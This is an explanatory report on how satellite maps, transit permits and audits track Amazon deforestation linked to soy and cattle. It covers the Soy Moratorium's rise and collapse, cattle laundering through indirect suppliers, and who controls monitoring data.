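Frequent cloud over the Amazon is less of a problem for detecting clearing than for detecting methane, because a clearing stays visible for months or years, while a leak that stops before the next clear image goes undetected. If a satellite has a 20 percent chance of a clear view on each pass, independently of the other passes, it has an 89 percent chance of at least one clear view in ten passes.

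Radar satellites can monitor forests in cloudy weather because they send out microwaves, which pass through cloud, and record the echo. A forest canopy usually returns a stronger echo than smooth, bare ground, so a sudden drop suggests clearing. Wet soil and felled trunks can also return a strong echo, which may delay detection until the ground dries or someone removes the wood.

Brazil's National Institute for Space Research (INPE) runs two monitoring systems for the Amazon. Each year, PRODES uses detailed images to map clearings of at least 6.25 hectares. DETER uses coarser but more frequent images to issue rapid alerts, so that inspectors can reach a clearing while it is still growing.

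DETER and PRODES give different totals for August 2025 to July 2026. DETER's alerts covered 2,874 square kilometres (Brandão, *Desmatamento na Amazônia cai 36,87% no último ano*, 2026), while PRODES's preliminary estimate is 3,335 square kilometres (EconoTimes, *Brazil Estimates Amazon Deforestation Fell 41.8% to a Record Low*, 2026). Inspectors need DETER's alerts because they are fast, but PRODES's annual map is better evidence of whether a particular field was forest on a particular date.

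### What counts as forest, and from when

Deforestation is the complete removal of a forest, usually to make way for pasture or crops. Degradation is damage that leaves part of the forest standing, as when loggers take the most valuable trees or a fire burns the undergrowth. Degradation is harder to detect from above because the canopy can close again within a few years. A pledge against deforestation needs a cut-off date, and products from land cleared after that date violate the pledge.

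PRODES records only the first clearing of old forest. If trees grow back and someone clears them again, PRODES doesn't add the second clearing to its annual total. Other definitions count regrown trees as forest once they are tall and dense enough. The United Nations Food and Agriculture Organization, for example, requires an area of at least half a hectare, trees taller than 5 metres and a canopy that covers more than 10 percent of the ground.

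Suppose loggers thinned the forest on a 30-hectare plot in 2003. A rancher cleared it in 2007 and soon abandoned the pasture. Trees grew back, and in 2017 a farmer cleared them to plant soy. Whether that soy is compliant depends on the definition and the date:

| Cut-off date | If only the first clearing of old forest counts | If clearing regrown forest also counts |
|---|---|---|
| 24 July 2006, the moratorium's first date | non-compliant | non-compliant |
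| 22 July 2008, its later date | compliant | non-compliant |
| 31 December 2020, the date in the European Union's deforestation law | compliant | compliant |

A trader and a campaign group could agree on every image of this plot and still disagree about the soy grown there. The moratorium used PRODES's definition, so once it adopted the 2008 cutoff date, traders who had signed it could buy the crop.

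The later date also excused up to two years of clearing. The traders adopted it to match a date in Brazil's Forest Code, the law on how much forest landowners must keep, which Congress revised in 2012. Some people have since proposed moving the date to 2020 to match the European law. A cut-off date deters clearing only if landowners believe it won't move, and Rausch, Reis and colleagues (2026) warn in *The rise and fall of the Amazon Soy Moratorium* that this change could lead landowners to expect further amnesties.

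### From a soy field to a blocked farm

In May 2006 Greenpeace published a report that linked three American traders, Cargill, Bunge and ADM, to the destruction of the Amazon. Two months later, two trade associations announced a two-year ban on buying soy from newly cleared land there. Their members bought about 90 percent of the region's soy, according to *Brazil's Amazon Soy Moratorium reduced deforestation* (Heilmayr, Rausch and colleagues, 2020). The associations kept renewing the ban, and in 2016 they extended it indefinitely.

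A working group of traders, campaign groups and government agencies ran the monitoring. Each year it commissioned a satellite map of the Amazon's soy fields. In municipalities with a sizeable soy area (the threshold was 5,000 hectares in most years), it laid the new fields over PRODES's map of clearing since July 2008. Where the two overlapped, the group looked up the location in the Rural Environmental Registry, a government database of farm boundaries. It used these records and field visits to list the farms in violation, and traders had to consult the list before buying. Auditors checked the traders' purchases every year.

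The working group blocked farms that had turned more than 25 hectares of cleared forest into soy, according to *Fim da Moratória da Soja coloca em risco 13 Mha na Amazônia* (Rajão, Valdiones and colleagues, 2026). If a 1,000-hectare farm had a new 40-hectare soy field on forest that the owner cleared in 2015, traders would have to refuse the farm's entire crop, including soy from land cleared decades earlier. Analysts could hardly miss the field, which would fill more than 400 pixels of 30 by 30 metres. In the 2022/23 season the group blocked about 2,000 farms, 5 percent of the total, with 250,000 hectares of non-compliant soy.

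Soy suits satellite monitoring because a field is easy to see, stays in one place and has a registered boundary, so a second analyst can later check the first one's work. The crop also turns green, ripens and is harvested on a schedule that distinguishes it from pasture. Methane and cattle are harder to track, because a methane plume drifts and may vanish within an hour, and cattle can pass through several ranches before slaughter.

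Outsiders could repeat most of these steps without the traders' cooperation, because the clearing maps and farm boundaries are public. But to check whether a trader had bought soy from a blocked farm, auditors had to see the trader's purchase records.

Under these thresholds, a farmer could clear 6 hectares without appearing on PRODES's map, or plant soy on 24 newly cleared hectares and appear on the map without going on the list. In Dialogue Earth's *Could end of soy pact lead to Amazon deforestation surge?*, Luciana Gatti, a senior researcher at INPE, said that small-scale deforestation continued and that growers never fully complied with the pact.

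Because the list named farms, an owner with two of them might also sell soy from the blocked farm as if it came from the other. An auditor could catch some of this by comparing a farm's sales with what it could grow. At a yield of 3.5 tonnes a hectare, a farm with 1,000 hectares of soy produces 3,500 tonnes, so sales of 5,000 tonnes would be suspicious. Again, the auditor would need sales records, since satellites can't show which farm a truckload of soy came from. De Oliveira, Fearnside and Börner argue in *Reviver a Moratória da Soja* (2026) that Brazil should keep the pact and close its loopholes.

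Blocked growers could also sell to buyers outside the pact. Rajão and colleagues report that these growers often turned to cooperatives and smaller traders, usually at a lower price. The penalty was this loss in price, which depended on how much of the market the pact's members controlled. The researchers put the large multinational members' share of the Amazon's soy at about 60 percent, well below the 90 percent usually quoted for the pact. The 60 percent figure may leave out smaller members. If it covers all members, blocked growers had many other buyers.

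### How much clearing the pact prevented

Before the pact, about 30 percent of soy expansion in the Amazon replaced forest. Rajão and colleagues report that growers have since added 6 million hectares of soy, with only 4 percent of it replacing forest.

But forest clearing for all purposes was already falling by then. The government had tightened enforcement and protected more land, and soy prices later fell. To separate the pact's effect from these causes, Heilmayr and colleagues compared points on a 2-kilometre grid covering the Amazon's southern and eastern edge and the neighbouring Cerrado, a savanna that the pact did not cover. They used satellite maps to determine whether and when the forest at each point was cleared between 2002 and 2016.

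They first compared land within the Amazon. After 2006, the annual rate of clearing fell by 0.98 percentage points more on land suitable for soy than on other land. Government policy applied to both, but the pact should mainly affect land where soy can grow. Lower soy prices could have had the same effect, though, so the researchers made the same comparison in the Cerrado, which the pact did not cover. There the rate fell by 0.42 points more on soy-suitable land. The difference between the two results is 0.56 points. The full model, which also adjusts for differences between places and years, gives 0.66, plus or minus 0.32.

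After 2006, the Amazon's soy-suitable land lost about 1.1 percent of its forest a year, compared with an estimated rate of nearly 1.8 percent without the pact. The researchers calculate that the pact reduced clearing by 35 percent over ten years and spared 1.8 million hectares (18,000 square kilometres) of forest, with a wide uncertainty range of 0.9 to 2.7 million hectares.

The 35 percent figure, which Rausch and colleagues repeated in *Science* in July 2026, is the difference between actual clearing on soy-suitable land, for any purpose, and estimated clearing without the pact. Some press reports wrongly described it as a fall in soy-linked deforestation. Clearing on soy-suitable land fell by much more than 35 percent over the period, and the pact accounts for about a quarter of that fall.

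The best evidence that monitoring mattered comes from differences within the pact's territory. Heilmayr and colleagues found that the pact had no significant effect where the working group did not monitor and farms were not in the registry. Where the group monitored and farms were registered, the annual rate of clearing fell by about 1.5 percentage points. Registration alone had no detectable effect. Part of this pattern may reflect where the group chose to monitor, since it picked the municipalities with the most soy, where a ban had the most clearing to prevent.

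Gatti raises a more serious objection, that ranchers cleared the forest first and soy followed. Planting soy on pasture cleared after July 2008 still violated the pact. But growers could buy older pasture, and the ranchers who sold it could use the money to clear forest elsewhere. That clearing would appear on the map as pasture, with no link to soy. Heilmayr and colleagues looked for such clearing by repeating the analysis on land that had not become soy by 2017. They found no significant increase in clearing in the Amazon or the nearby Cerrado relative to more distant parts of the Cerrado.

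The pact could also have pushed soy growers into the Cerrado, where about half of Brazil's soy grows. That would damage the Cerrado and make the pact look more effective than it was, because the Cerrado is the comparison region. Displaced growers would probably settle near the border first, but soy-suitable land close to the border did not lose forest faster than land farther away. The researchers say they cannot rule out effects at greater distances. Rausch and colleagues also acknowledge evidence that some clearing may have moved to other regions.

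An effect of roughly the published size therefore seems likely for the Amazon, while the net effect on the world's forests remains unknown.

### The complaint about legal clearing

Under the Forest Code, landowners in the Amazon must generally keep 80 percent of their land as forest. The owner of 1,000 hectares of forest could legally clear 200 with a permit and plant soy on them, but traders in the moratorium would still refuse the crop. The growers' association Aprosoja called this a private restriction with no legal basis and no compensation. Its Mato Grosso branch put the cost to that state, Brazil's largest soy producer, at 20 billion reais ($3.8 billion), according to Swissinfo's *Sustainable soy*.

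Most blocked growers probably did not have this grievance, because lawful clearing was rare. Rajão and colleagues report that 97 percent of the clearing on blocked farms was unauthorised. According to the headline of the news article they cite, the statistic is slightly different: 97 percent of the blocked farms in Mato Grosso had no licence.

The amount of land that the pact kept lawful growers from using is harder to determine. Rausch and colleagues estimate that owners of soy farms in the Amazon could still legally clear only about 60,000 hectares of forest, equal to less than 1 percent of the region's soy area. Rajão and colleagues count 835,000 hectares of surplus vegetation that the authorities could permit owners to clear on farms with at least a hectare of soy. That is about 14 times as much, and roughly a tenth of the soy area. The two estimates may cover different farms and land,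 but the growers' complaint looks much weaker with the first than with the second.

Rausch and colleagues also found no systematic difference between the average prices farmers received inside and outside the pact's territory. This is evidence against the claim that the traders pushed down prices for everyone, but blocked growers could still have lost money. If 5 percent of farms had to accept 10 percent less for their soy, the average price would fall by only half a percent, which would be hard to detect.

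Two of the article's six authors work for WWF-Brazil and Greenpeace Brazil. Both organisations belonged to the working group and supported the pact in court. WWF-Switzerland helped pay for the research. The authors disclose these interests and have published their data and code, so critics can check the calculations.

Enforcing the Forest Code instead of the soy pledge would satisfy the growers but make compliance harder for outsiders to check. Satellite images alone are enough to tell whether a field complies with a fixed cutoff date, but judging whether clearing was legal also requires checking permits and working out how much forest the owner must keep. That judgement can change later, because the law lets some owners regularise past violations.

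### How the traders came to leave

None of the challenges that ended the pact relied on an error in the maps. In 2024 Mato Grosso passed a law that denies tax benefits and public land to companies in agreements with stricter environmental rules than legislation requires. Swissinfo reports an estimate that the traders received 4.7 billion reais ($890 million) in tax benefits between 2019 and 2024, including about 1.5 billion reais each for ADM and Bunge. The Supreme Court first suspended the law. STF (2025), a written vote in the case, records that the justice in charge then restored its key article from 1 January 2026, reasoning that a state need not grant new tax benefits to companies that demand more than legislation does.

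The second challenge came from Brazil's competition authority, CADE. The agriculture committee of the lower house of Congress had complained that competing traders were setting purchase conditions together, as a cartel would. The shared list had made monitoring cheap and uniform, but it also exposed the traders to this accusation. In August 2025 CADE ordered the working group to stop auditing and publishing reports, and to remove the pact's documents from its website. The Supreme Court put the order on hold.

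ABIOVE, the association of the main traders, and its members withdrew from the pact in January 2026. The court sent the dispute to mediation in March, and by July the pact's website no longer listed any companies, according to Mongabay's *End of Brazil's soy moratorium risks millions of hectares of Amazon rainforest* (2026).

On 12 August the Supreme Court upheld both the state laws and the legality of the pact. Richter (2026) reports in *Maioria do Supremo decide validar Moratória da Soja* that it also ordered CADE to close its cases. Justice Flávio Dino, who wrote the leading opinion, said nothing prevented companies from agreeing on such terms. Three justices dissented in part because they thought CADE should decide whether the pact was lawful.

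Traders may therefore revive the moratorium, but they would lose tax benefits in the states with such laws. By July 2026, those states were Mato Grosso, Rondônia, Tocantins and Maranhão (Bouças, 2026, *End of soy moratorium could add 1.4m hectares to Amazon deforestation*). A revival looks unlikely. ABIOVE welcomed the ruling but referred to the pact in the past tense, and the Mato Grosso growers promised to fight any successor (Sá Pessoa, 2026, *Brazil Supreme Court upholds laws that led to downfall of Amazon soy*).

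ABIOVE says its members will meet the demands of world markets individually. Outsiders can still map new soy on cleared land, but without a shared list and joint audits they will find it harder to learn who buys it. A trader could also truthfully tell European customers that their soy comes from long-cleared land while selling soy from newly cleared land elsewhere, so the clearing would continue.

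### The forecast and the falling alerts

Rausch and colleagues predict that the end of the pact will cause 1.4 million (± 0.67 million) hectares of additional deforestation over the next decade. They based this forecast on the earlier estimate of the pact's effect, so it is uncertain for the same reasons, and it also assumes the effect will stay about the same size. It leaves out the Amazon's growing biofuel industry, which could increase demand for soy.

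Aprosoja replied that deforestation alerts had fallen by 37.5 percent between August 2025 and May 2026, while the pact was collapsing. It also objected that the forecast includes illegal clearing even though Brazil had not loosened its laws. The second objection is weak because laws do not stop all illegal clearing, which is more profitable when large traders will buy the soy.

Figures published since then support Aprosoja's first point. In October INPE reported in *Brasil alcança menores taxas de desmatamento da série histórica na Amazônia* that annual clearing had fallen by 41.8 percent in the Amazon and 23.8 percent in the Cerrado, to the lowest rate on record in each. The traders' exit did not cause an immediate surge in clearing.

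But the forecast compares clearing with what it would have been if the pact had survived, so total clearing can fall even if the forecast is correct. Spread evenly over ten years, 1.4 million hectares is 1,400 square kilometres a year, which is less than the recent fall in Amazon clearing of about 2,400 square kilometres. The pact was also still in force for the first five of the 12 months, and newly cleared land often takes a year or more to become a soy field.

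Still, the forecast 1,400 square kilometres is a large share of the latest annual total of 3,335. If the whole effect had already occurred, clearing with the pact in place would have been only about 1,900, which is hard to believe. Either most of the effect is still to come, or the forecast is too high for a period of strong enforcement. Researchers could find out which by repeating the 2020 comparison with maps from after January 2026, to see whether clearing on the Amazon's soy-suitable land rises relative to other land there and to the Cerrado.

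## Cattle and the limits of tracing deforestation to a buyer

Cattle, unlike soy fields, move from farm to farm. *Brazil's cattle supply chain is contaminated with deforestation*, by Gibbs, Skidmore and colleagues, reports that an average animal passes through three farms before slaughter, and the slaughterhouse deals only with the last. A satellite can detect every clearing on the first farm but cannot show who bought the animals that grazed there.

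Ranching also accounts for more deforestation than soy in the Amazon as a whole. *Tracing responsibility* (del Giudice, Bellezoni and colleagues, 2026) reports that nearly 90 percent of the land cleared there over the past four decades became pasture.

### The cattle agreements

In 2009, under pressure from Greenpeace and other groups, Brazil's four largest meatpackers promised to stop buying cattle from ranches that cleared any forest after October of that year. The four were JBS, Marfrig, Minerva and Bertin, which JBS soon bought. Individual slaughterhouses also began signing legally binding agreements with federal prosecutors, who had threatened to sue them. These agreements are looser because they ban only cattle from land cleared illegally after 22 July 2008. Researchers call the promise and the legally binding agreements together the "cattle agreements".

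A direct supplier is a ranch that sells cattle to the slaughterhouse, and an indirect supplier is a ranch that sells to a direct supplier or to another indirect one. An unlisted property belongs to the same owner as one of these ranches but never appears in the cattle sales records, although cattle may graze there. The agreements cover both direct and indirect suppliers, but slaughterhouses routinely check only the direct ones, as do the annual audits that prosecutors require.

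### A laundering sale, step by step

Suppose a rancher clears 200 hectares of forest in 2021 and raises calves on the new pasture. The clearing appears on the government's annual map, so slaughterhouses in the agreements may not buy from this ranch. In 2023 the rancher sells 60 young males to a neighbour whose pasture dates from the 1990s. The state animal health agency issues a transit permit, and the animals join 300 similar cattle on the neighbour's land. A year later the neighbour sells 120 animals to a slaughterhouse, with a permit that lists the neighbour's ranch as the origin. The slaughterhouse compares the ranch's boundary with the clearing map, finds no recent clearing and pays for the cattle.

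Every document in this chain is accurate, but the slaughterhouse sees only the second permit, which contains no information about the first ranch. Nobody can tell how many of the 120 animals came from the cleared land. The number could be anywhere from none to all 60.

Moving cattle from one ranch to another is cattle laundering if the purpose is to hide where the animals came from. But many ranches breed calves and sell them to others for fattening, and the permits for an honest sale look the same. Sá Pessoa (2026), in *Meat-packer JBS faces complaints filed in Europe*, notes that such transfers are routine and not evidence of wrongdoing by themselves.

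Human Rights Watch's *Tainted* (2025) traced five supply chains from illegal ranches in Pará, a state in the eastern Amazon, to JBS. In February 2021, one rancher moved 66 cattle from a ranch inside the Cachoeira Seca Indigenous territory to a farm outside it. Between April and September, that farm sold 2,548 cattle to the JBS slaughterhouse in Marabá. The ages and sexes on the permits were compatible, so some or all of the 66 could have been among them, but Human Rights Watch says it could not establish that they were. If all 66 went to JBS, they would have made up 2.6 percent of the cattle the farm sold to the slaughterhouse in that period.

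An owner with two ranches can route cattle from one through the other without a neighbour's help. Greenpeace Brazil's *Cooking the Planet* (2025) alleges that a family in Pará used one farm, which had sold to JBS for several years, as a hub for cattle from another of its farms, a property of more than 10,000 hectares. An owner can also sell the second ranch's cattle under the first ranch's name, so that no permit records the move and the second ranch does not appear in the paperwork.

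### Joining permits to property maps

Two government records can expose many of these chains. To control disease, Brazil requires ranchers to register an animal transit permit (GTA) before they move cattle. The permit lists the number, sex and age of the animals, the purpose of the move, and the properties of origin and destination, but not the ranch's boundaries. Those are in the Rural Environmental Registry, which the soy traders also used, but which doesn't record sales.

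Gibbs and colleagues downloaded more than four million permit records from 2013 to 2018 for Mato Grosso and Pará, the two largest cattle states in the Amazon. They identified each selling property by its municipality, farm name and owner's tax number, then searched the registry and other public land databases for a match. When they found one, they could overlay the property's boundary on PRODES's clearing map.

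The researchers then worked backwards from the slaughterhouses. A property that sold cattle for slaughter to a company in the agreements counted as a direct supplier that year. A property that had sold cattle to a direct supplier for some other purpose, such as fattening, within the previous two years counted as an indirect supplier. They chose two years because most cattle spend less than two years on the fattening ranch. To find unlisted properties, they looked for other land with the same owner in the same municipality.

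Of the 94,571 properties mapped this way, 88 percent supplied slaughterhouses in the agreements, directly or through one other ranch. These suppliers' properties, including unlisted ones, lost about 920,000 hectares of forest between 2009 and 2017.

| Type of property | Forest cleared, hectares | Share of total | Routinely checked by slaughterhouses? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct suppliers | 176,512 | 19% | yes |
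| Direct suppliers' unlisted properties | 204,670 | 22% | no |
| Indirect suppliers | 315,222 | 34% | no |
| Indirect suppliers' unlisted properties | 224,556 | 24% | no |

Eighty-one percent of the clearing was on properties that the slaughterhouses did not monitor, and the other 19 percent was on ranches they should have been checking. Little of it is likely to have been legal, since only 6 percent of the mapped properties still had enough forest in 2008 for their owners to clear some legally.

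The 81 percent figure depends on counting unlisted properties, which have the weakest evidence connecting them to beef. The researchers know who owns these properties but have no record of cattle leaving them, so some of the land may have supplied no cattle. Without unlisted properties, indirect suppliers account for 64 percent of the clearing. That is still nearly twice as much as direct suppliers, although indirect suppliers held less than half as much land.

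### The sellers that the study could not map

The researchers mapped only 37 percent of the 254,624 sellers listed in the permits. Misspelled names, rented land, and permits in the name of a relative or employee prevented matches. But the mapped properties sold 66 percent of the cattle. The number of sellers is also too high, because a ranch listed under two spellings counts twice. Brazil's agricultural census found only about 166,000 cattle establishments in the same area, although it may define them differently.

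The researchers could map 64 percent of direct suppliers but only 38 percent of indirect ones, so they probably missed more clearing among the indirect suppliers. They also traced the chain back only one step from the direct supplier, so a ranch that bred calves two sales earlier was not counted as a supplier unless it also sold to someone closer to the slaughterhouse.

It is harder to say whether ranchers changed their behaviour to avoid the checks. Before the agreements, 36 percent of direct suppliers and 33 percent of indirect suppliers cleared forest. Afterwards, among ranches that still had forest in 2009, 28 percent of direct suppliers and 40 percent of indirect suppliers did. The agreements may have discouraged direct suppliers from clearing, or ranchers who wanted to clear may have started selling indirectly.

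Part of the change may come from how the study labels ranches. More than 11,000 direct suppliers stopped selling to these slaughterhouses during the period, and the researchers treated them as indirect suppliers from then on. A ranch that had cleared forest while it was a direct supplier therefore later counted as an indirect supplier with clearing. The permits don't record why these ranches stopped selling directly. Some owners may have turned to laundering after a slaughterhouse blocked them, while others may have switched from fattening cattle to breeding them.

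The records also stop in 2018, and the study covers two states. Four of the researchers disclose a consulting relationship with the National Wildlife Federation, a conservation group that works on the same projects. Other researchers can request the data, but the team cannot publish it because it contains personal information, so the result is harder to check than the soy maps.

### How a few ranches reach most of the cattle

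On average, a direct supplier bought from 6 indirect suppliers a year. The largest 5 percent of direct suppliers, which sold nearly 60 percent of the cattle, bought from an average of 26. A supplier that buys from many ranches is likely to buy from at least one that has cleared forest, even if few ranches have.

If 10 percent of ranches have recent clearing, the chance that at least one of a buyer's 6 suppliers does is 1 − 0.9⁶, or 47 percent. The same formula gives the chance of catching a leak in repeated satellite passes. The table also includes a rate of 20 percent because the study found clearing on that share of indirect suppliers.

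| Number of ranches the buyer uses | If 10% have recent clearing | If 20% have recent clearing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 20% |
| 6 | 47% | 74% |
| 20 | 88% | 99% |
| 26 | 94% | 99.7% |

Including ranches one sale further back raises the chance again. If each of the 6 suppliers had bought from 6 different ranches, one direct supplier would have 42 ranches in its supply chain. If 10 percent of ranches had cleared forest, the chance that at least one of the 42 had done so would be 99 percent.

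The formula again assumes independent draws, but ranchers tend to buy nearby, and clearing is much more common in some places than in others. In Pará, 26 percent of direct and indirect suppliers had cleared forest, compared with 9 percent in Mato Grosso. Where ranches that cleared forest cluster together, some buyers deal with several of them and others with none, so fewer buyers are affected than the formula predicts.

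Consistent with this, the study linked 56 percent of direct suppliers to clearing, either on their own land or through a supplier. About 16 percent had cleared forest themselves, which implies that roughly half of the rest had bought from at least one ranch that had. The formula gives 74 percent for a single year. Clustering probably explains some of the difference. Many small ranches also buy from fewer than 6 others, and the researchers could not count purchases from ranches they could not map.

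### Should one animal taint a herd?

Gibbs and colleagues count all the cattle a direct supplier sells as linked to deforestation if it bought any from a ranch with clearing. By this strict rule, 80 percent of the cattle that went to slaughterhouses in the agreements were linked to deforestation. That 80 percent includes only 14 percent from direct suppliers with clearing on their own land, and 66 percent from suppliers that had cleared nothing themselves but had bought cattle from ranches with clearing.

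The main argument for the rule is that permits describe batches, so once the animals mix, a slaughterhouse cannot show that a particular steer came from a clean ranch. The researchers add that under Brazilian law a commercial link can itself create liability. There is also an economic argument. In the example above, the neighbour might send the 60 animals from the cleared ranch to a local butcher and sell only home-bred cattle to the large slaughterhouse. The slaughterhouse's beef would be clean, but the rancher who cleared the forest would still have found a buyer.

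Under this rule, almost no sizable supplier counts as clean, and 92 percent of the cattle from the largest direct suppliers count as tainted. A slaughterhouse that applied it would have to refuse most of its supply. A rancher who went from buying from five deforested ranches to one would get no credit, so ranchers would have little reason to improve.

The rule also greatly overstates how many animals came from ranches with clearing. Direct suppliers that had cleared nothing sold 17.8 million cattle that the rule counts as tainted, but they had bought only 3.6 million from indirect suppliers with clearing. If all 3.6 million went on to slaughterhouses in the agreements, they and the 3.8 million from direct suppliers that had cleared forest would make up about 27 percent of the slaughter. The true share could be higher, because this estimate leaves out ranches further back in the supply chain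 and those the researchers couldn't map.

The 80 percent figure is the right one for testing a company's claim that its beef is deforestation-free, because it measures how much of the supply the company cannot show to be so. The 27 percent figure is a closer estimate of how much beef came from ranches where forest was cleared.

### Pledges and audits

JBS, the world's largest meat company, first set itself a 2011 deadline for tracking its indirect suppliers, according to Human Rights Watch's *JBS Still Can’t Root Out Illegal Ranches from Its Supply Chain* (2025). At the 2022 United Nations climate conference, JBS, Marfrig and other companies set a new deadline of 2025 for cattle from indirect suppliers in the Amazon to be free of deforestation. Idec and Mighty Earth's *No zero, just deforestation* (2026) concludes that too many beef and soy companies still cannot guarantee that their supplies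 are free of deforestation. The two campaign groups ranked Marfrig first and JBS last among the three meatpackers they assessed. They based the scores on questionnaire answers and public documents, so the ranking compares how open the companies are and what they say about their processes, not how much forest their suppliers cleared. JBS did not return the questionnaire.

JBS then told Human Rights Watch that from January 2026 it would require every direct supplier to declare its own suppliers and submit permits to support the declaration. A rancher who buys from illegal ranches has a reason to leave those permits out. The slaughterhouse could catch some omissions by counting animals. A ranch that can breed at most 100 calves a year and declares purchases of 300 cannot keep selling 500. But the slaughterhouse would need the state's full set of permits to find out where the extra cattle came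 from.

In July 2026 JBS published a sustainability report that no longer mentioned its goal of ending deforestation in its Brazilian supply chains, according to SEJ's *World’s Largest Meat Company Abandons Climate and Deforestation Goals* (2026). Mirza (2026) reports in *JBS axes 2040 net-zero goal, citing ‘immense’ execution challenges* that the company also dropped its targets for cutting supply-chain emissions. Its binding agreements with prosecutors remain, but without the company's own deadline, outsiders have one less claim to check.

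The audits' results are much more favourable than the supply-chain study's. An audit that federal prosecutors published in 2023 found that 94 percent of JBS's cattle purchases came from legal sources. Minerva Foods reports 100 percent compliance in its latest audits but acknowledges that indirect suppliers remain a problem for the whole industry. The audits check whether the last ranch was compliant, so they would pass the sale in the laundering example, and their results are consistent with the findings of Gibbs and colleagues.

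Skidmore, Barrozo and colleagues (2024), in *Cattle supply chain fidelity in the Brazilian Amazon*, found that including suppliers further back in the chain would increase the number of transactions to monitor about tenfold. But the largest 1 percent of direct suppliers sell nearly half of the cattle, so slaughterhouses could cover much of their supply by starting with those ranches. Brazil's banking federation adopted a rule, due to start in 2025, that slaughterhouses must trace and monitor both direct and indirect suppliers to obtain credit.

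### Ear tags

A numbered ear tag would solve the mixing problem. If every calf had one from birth and all its moves were recorded in a database, the slaughterhouse could look up every ranch where an animal had lived. It could then refuse the 60 animals in the example and buy the neighbour's other 300.

Pará, which has 26 million cattle, planned to be the first Amazon state to do this. A 2023 decree required ranchers to start tagging in January 2026 and finish within a year. On 1 December 2025, the state's animal health agency was still reminding ranchers of the January date, according to Lima (2025). Two days later, the state moved the deadline to 31 December 2030 in the official gazette, according to Mano's *Brazil Amazonian state postpones cattle tracking key to preventing deforestation* (2025). Governor Helder Barbalho complained that foreign markets had not rewarded Pará for its efforts,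 according to Human Rights Watch's *Delay on Tracing Cattle Endangers Brazil's Amazon* (2026). The nonprofit Imaflora said the state was responding to ranchers who found the rules hard to carry out.

Brazil's national system is slower still, with a ban on moving untagged cattle starting on 1 January 2033. Until then, a state that acts alone can lose track of animals that cross its border. In one supply chain in *Tainted*, a rancher moved 57 cattle from an illegal ranch in Pará to a farm next door. That farm's owner later moved about 4,000 animals to another farm in Mato Grosso and sold 4,000 from there to JBS.

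A tag provides no record of an animal's life before tagging, so if a calf reaches its second ranch untagged, its official record could omit the first. Tagging could also split the market, with cattle not linked to deforestation going to slaughterhouses in the agreements and the rest to other buyers, while the clearing continued. Gibbs and colleagues warn of this risk and want authorities to keep enforcing the law on each property even after every animal has a tag.

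### Access to the permits

Until tagging is complete, outsiders depend on transit permits, which have become harder to get. Gibbs and her colleagues could download theirs from the two states' open websites. The Nelson Institute's *Despite commitments, Brazil’s beef sector tainted by purchases from protected lands* reports that this information became less available from the start of 2019, though Pará still published its own records at the time. The institute adds that the loss made it harder for slaughterhouses to monitor their indirect suppliers. Human Rights Watch reports that animal health agencies have refused to share the data even with judges and environmental authorities.

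Privacy is an obstacle because the permits contain owners' names and tax numbers. Removing these details before publication would protect the ranchers, but researchers use them to match permits to properties. Agencies could avoid this problem by printing the property's registry number on every permit. Pará has ordered this, but by 2024 only about 20 percent of its permits had the number.

Some outsiders still obtain cattle movement records. In November 2026 a coalition of advocacy groups filed 14 complaints in Europe against JBS and its banks and advisers. The coalition relied on an analysis by the nonprofit AidEnvironment, which had combined these records with maps of cleared land for 21 JBS slaughterhouses in five states. Sá Pessoa reports that the analysis identified 3,329 direct and 9,247 indirect suppliers.

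According to *JBS é denunciada por lavagem de dinheiro ligada a desmatamento ilegal* (Ojeda, 2026), the coalition says JBS may be linked to more than 6.5 million hectares of clearing between 1988 and 2026. Because that period begins 20 years before the earliest cut-off date in the cattle agreements, the total includes an unknown amount of clearing that the agreements do not prohibit.

JBS replied that it had received neither the data nor the method and could not assess the allegations. It also said that it uses satellite images to check each transaction and automatically blocks farms with illegal deforestation. As quoted by Sá Pessoa, JBS does not mention indirect suppliers. Its complaint about the data is fair, because a company can't correct a wrong match between a permit and a ranch without knowing which ranches are on the list.

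## Who owns the satellites and who may see the data

A satellite can measure a company's activities without the company's cooperation, but it can still depend on a government, a donor or a paying customer. Whoever controls the satellite can stop paying for new measurements or withhold existing ones, just as Brazilian agencies made cattle harder to trace by withholding transit permits.

### Four kinds of independence

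An instrument is independent of the company it measures if the company has no say in where the instrument points, what its operators publish or whether it keeps running. It is independent of government if neither the state that regulates the company nor the state that owns the instrument has a say in these things. It is independent of its funder if the measurements and their publication would continue even if the funder disliked the results or ran out of money. The fourth part of independence is open access, which means that anyone may obtain the raw data and methods, repeat the analysis and publish the answer.

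A government satellite may be independent of oil companies, but a minister could still withhold an embarrassing figure. A charity's satellite may be independent of both companies and ministers but stop working when donations end. Open access to the data does not prevent such pressure, but it makes the effects easier to detect, because anyone with the original images can check a published figure against them.

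### Landsat and Copernicus

The United States has photographed the world's land from its Landsat satellites since 1972. Until 2008, an image from the newest satellite cost about $600, so covering a region that needed 200 images would have cost a researcher $120,000 for a single date. The government then made the whole archive free. The European Union's Copernicus programme, which includes Sentinel-2 and Sentinel-5P, has a similar policy.

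Taxpayers pay for the Landsat and Sentinel-2 programmes. Anyone may download the images, usually within a few days, and may sell or republish work based on them. Landsat's pixels are 30 metres wide and Sentinel-2's are 10, which is fine enough to check most claims about soy fields.

Both programmes depend on governments rather than on the companies whose land they photograph. If one of those governments stopped paying, outsiders could keep using the old images, because many institutions hold copies and the licences allow it, but they would get no new images after the satellites failed.

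### Brazil's space institute in 2019

INPE, whose maps the soy traders used, is a federal agency, so the Brazilian government owns its monitoring systems and pays for most of their work. INPE publishes its maps for free. The preliminary PRODES total for the year to July usually comes out in October or November.

In July 2019, INPE's DETER alerts showed 88 percent more clearing in June than a year earlier. President Jair Bolsonaro told foreign journalists that the figures were lies and suggested that INPE's director, the physicist Ricardo Galvão, might be working for a nongovernmental organisation. Galvão publicly defended the data, and the government dismissed him in early August.

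The environment minister objected that some of June's alerts were for older clearings. Cloud can cause such delays, so the 88 percent figure was an unreliable measure of one month's change. But Galvão was right that clearing had increased. INPE's slower and more careful PRODES map, published that November, showed that clearing had risen by almost 30 percent over the year to 9,762 square kilometres, the highest total in more than a decade.

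Outsiders could check both sides' claims by comparing INPE's maps with free Landsat and Sentinel-2 images, or with alerts from a separate system run by the Brazilian nonprofit Imazon. If the government had altered the maps, outsiders would probably have noticed.

Delay is harder to prevent. INPE's 2021 report was dated 27 October, but the government did not publish the annual total until 18 November, just after the United Nations climate talks in Glasgow. The total had risen 22 percent.

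Funding is another weak point. In January 2022, INPE researchers warned that a lack of money would force them to stop mapping the Cerrado, though the mapping continued. If INPE stopped mapping the Amazon, others could map it from the free images, but traders, prosecutors and banks would lose the official map they all accept as the standard.

### MethaneSAT
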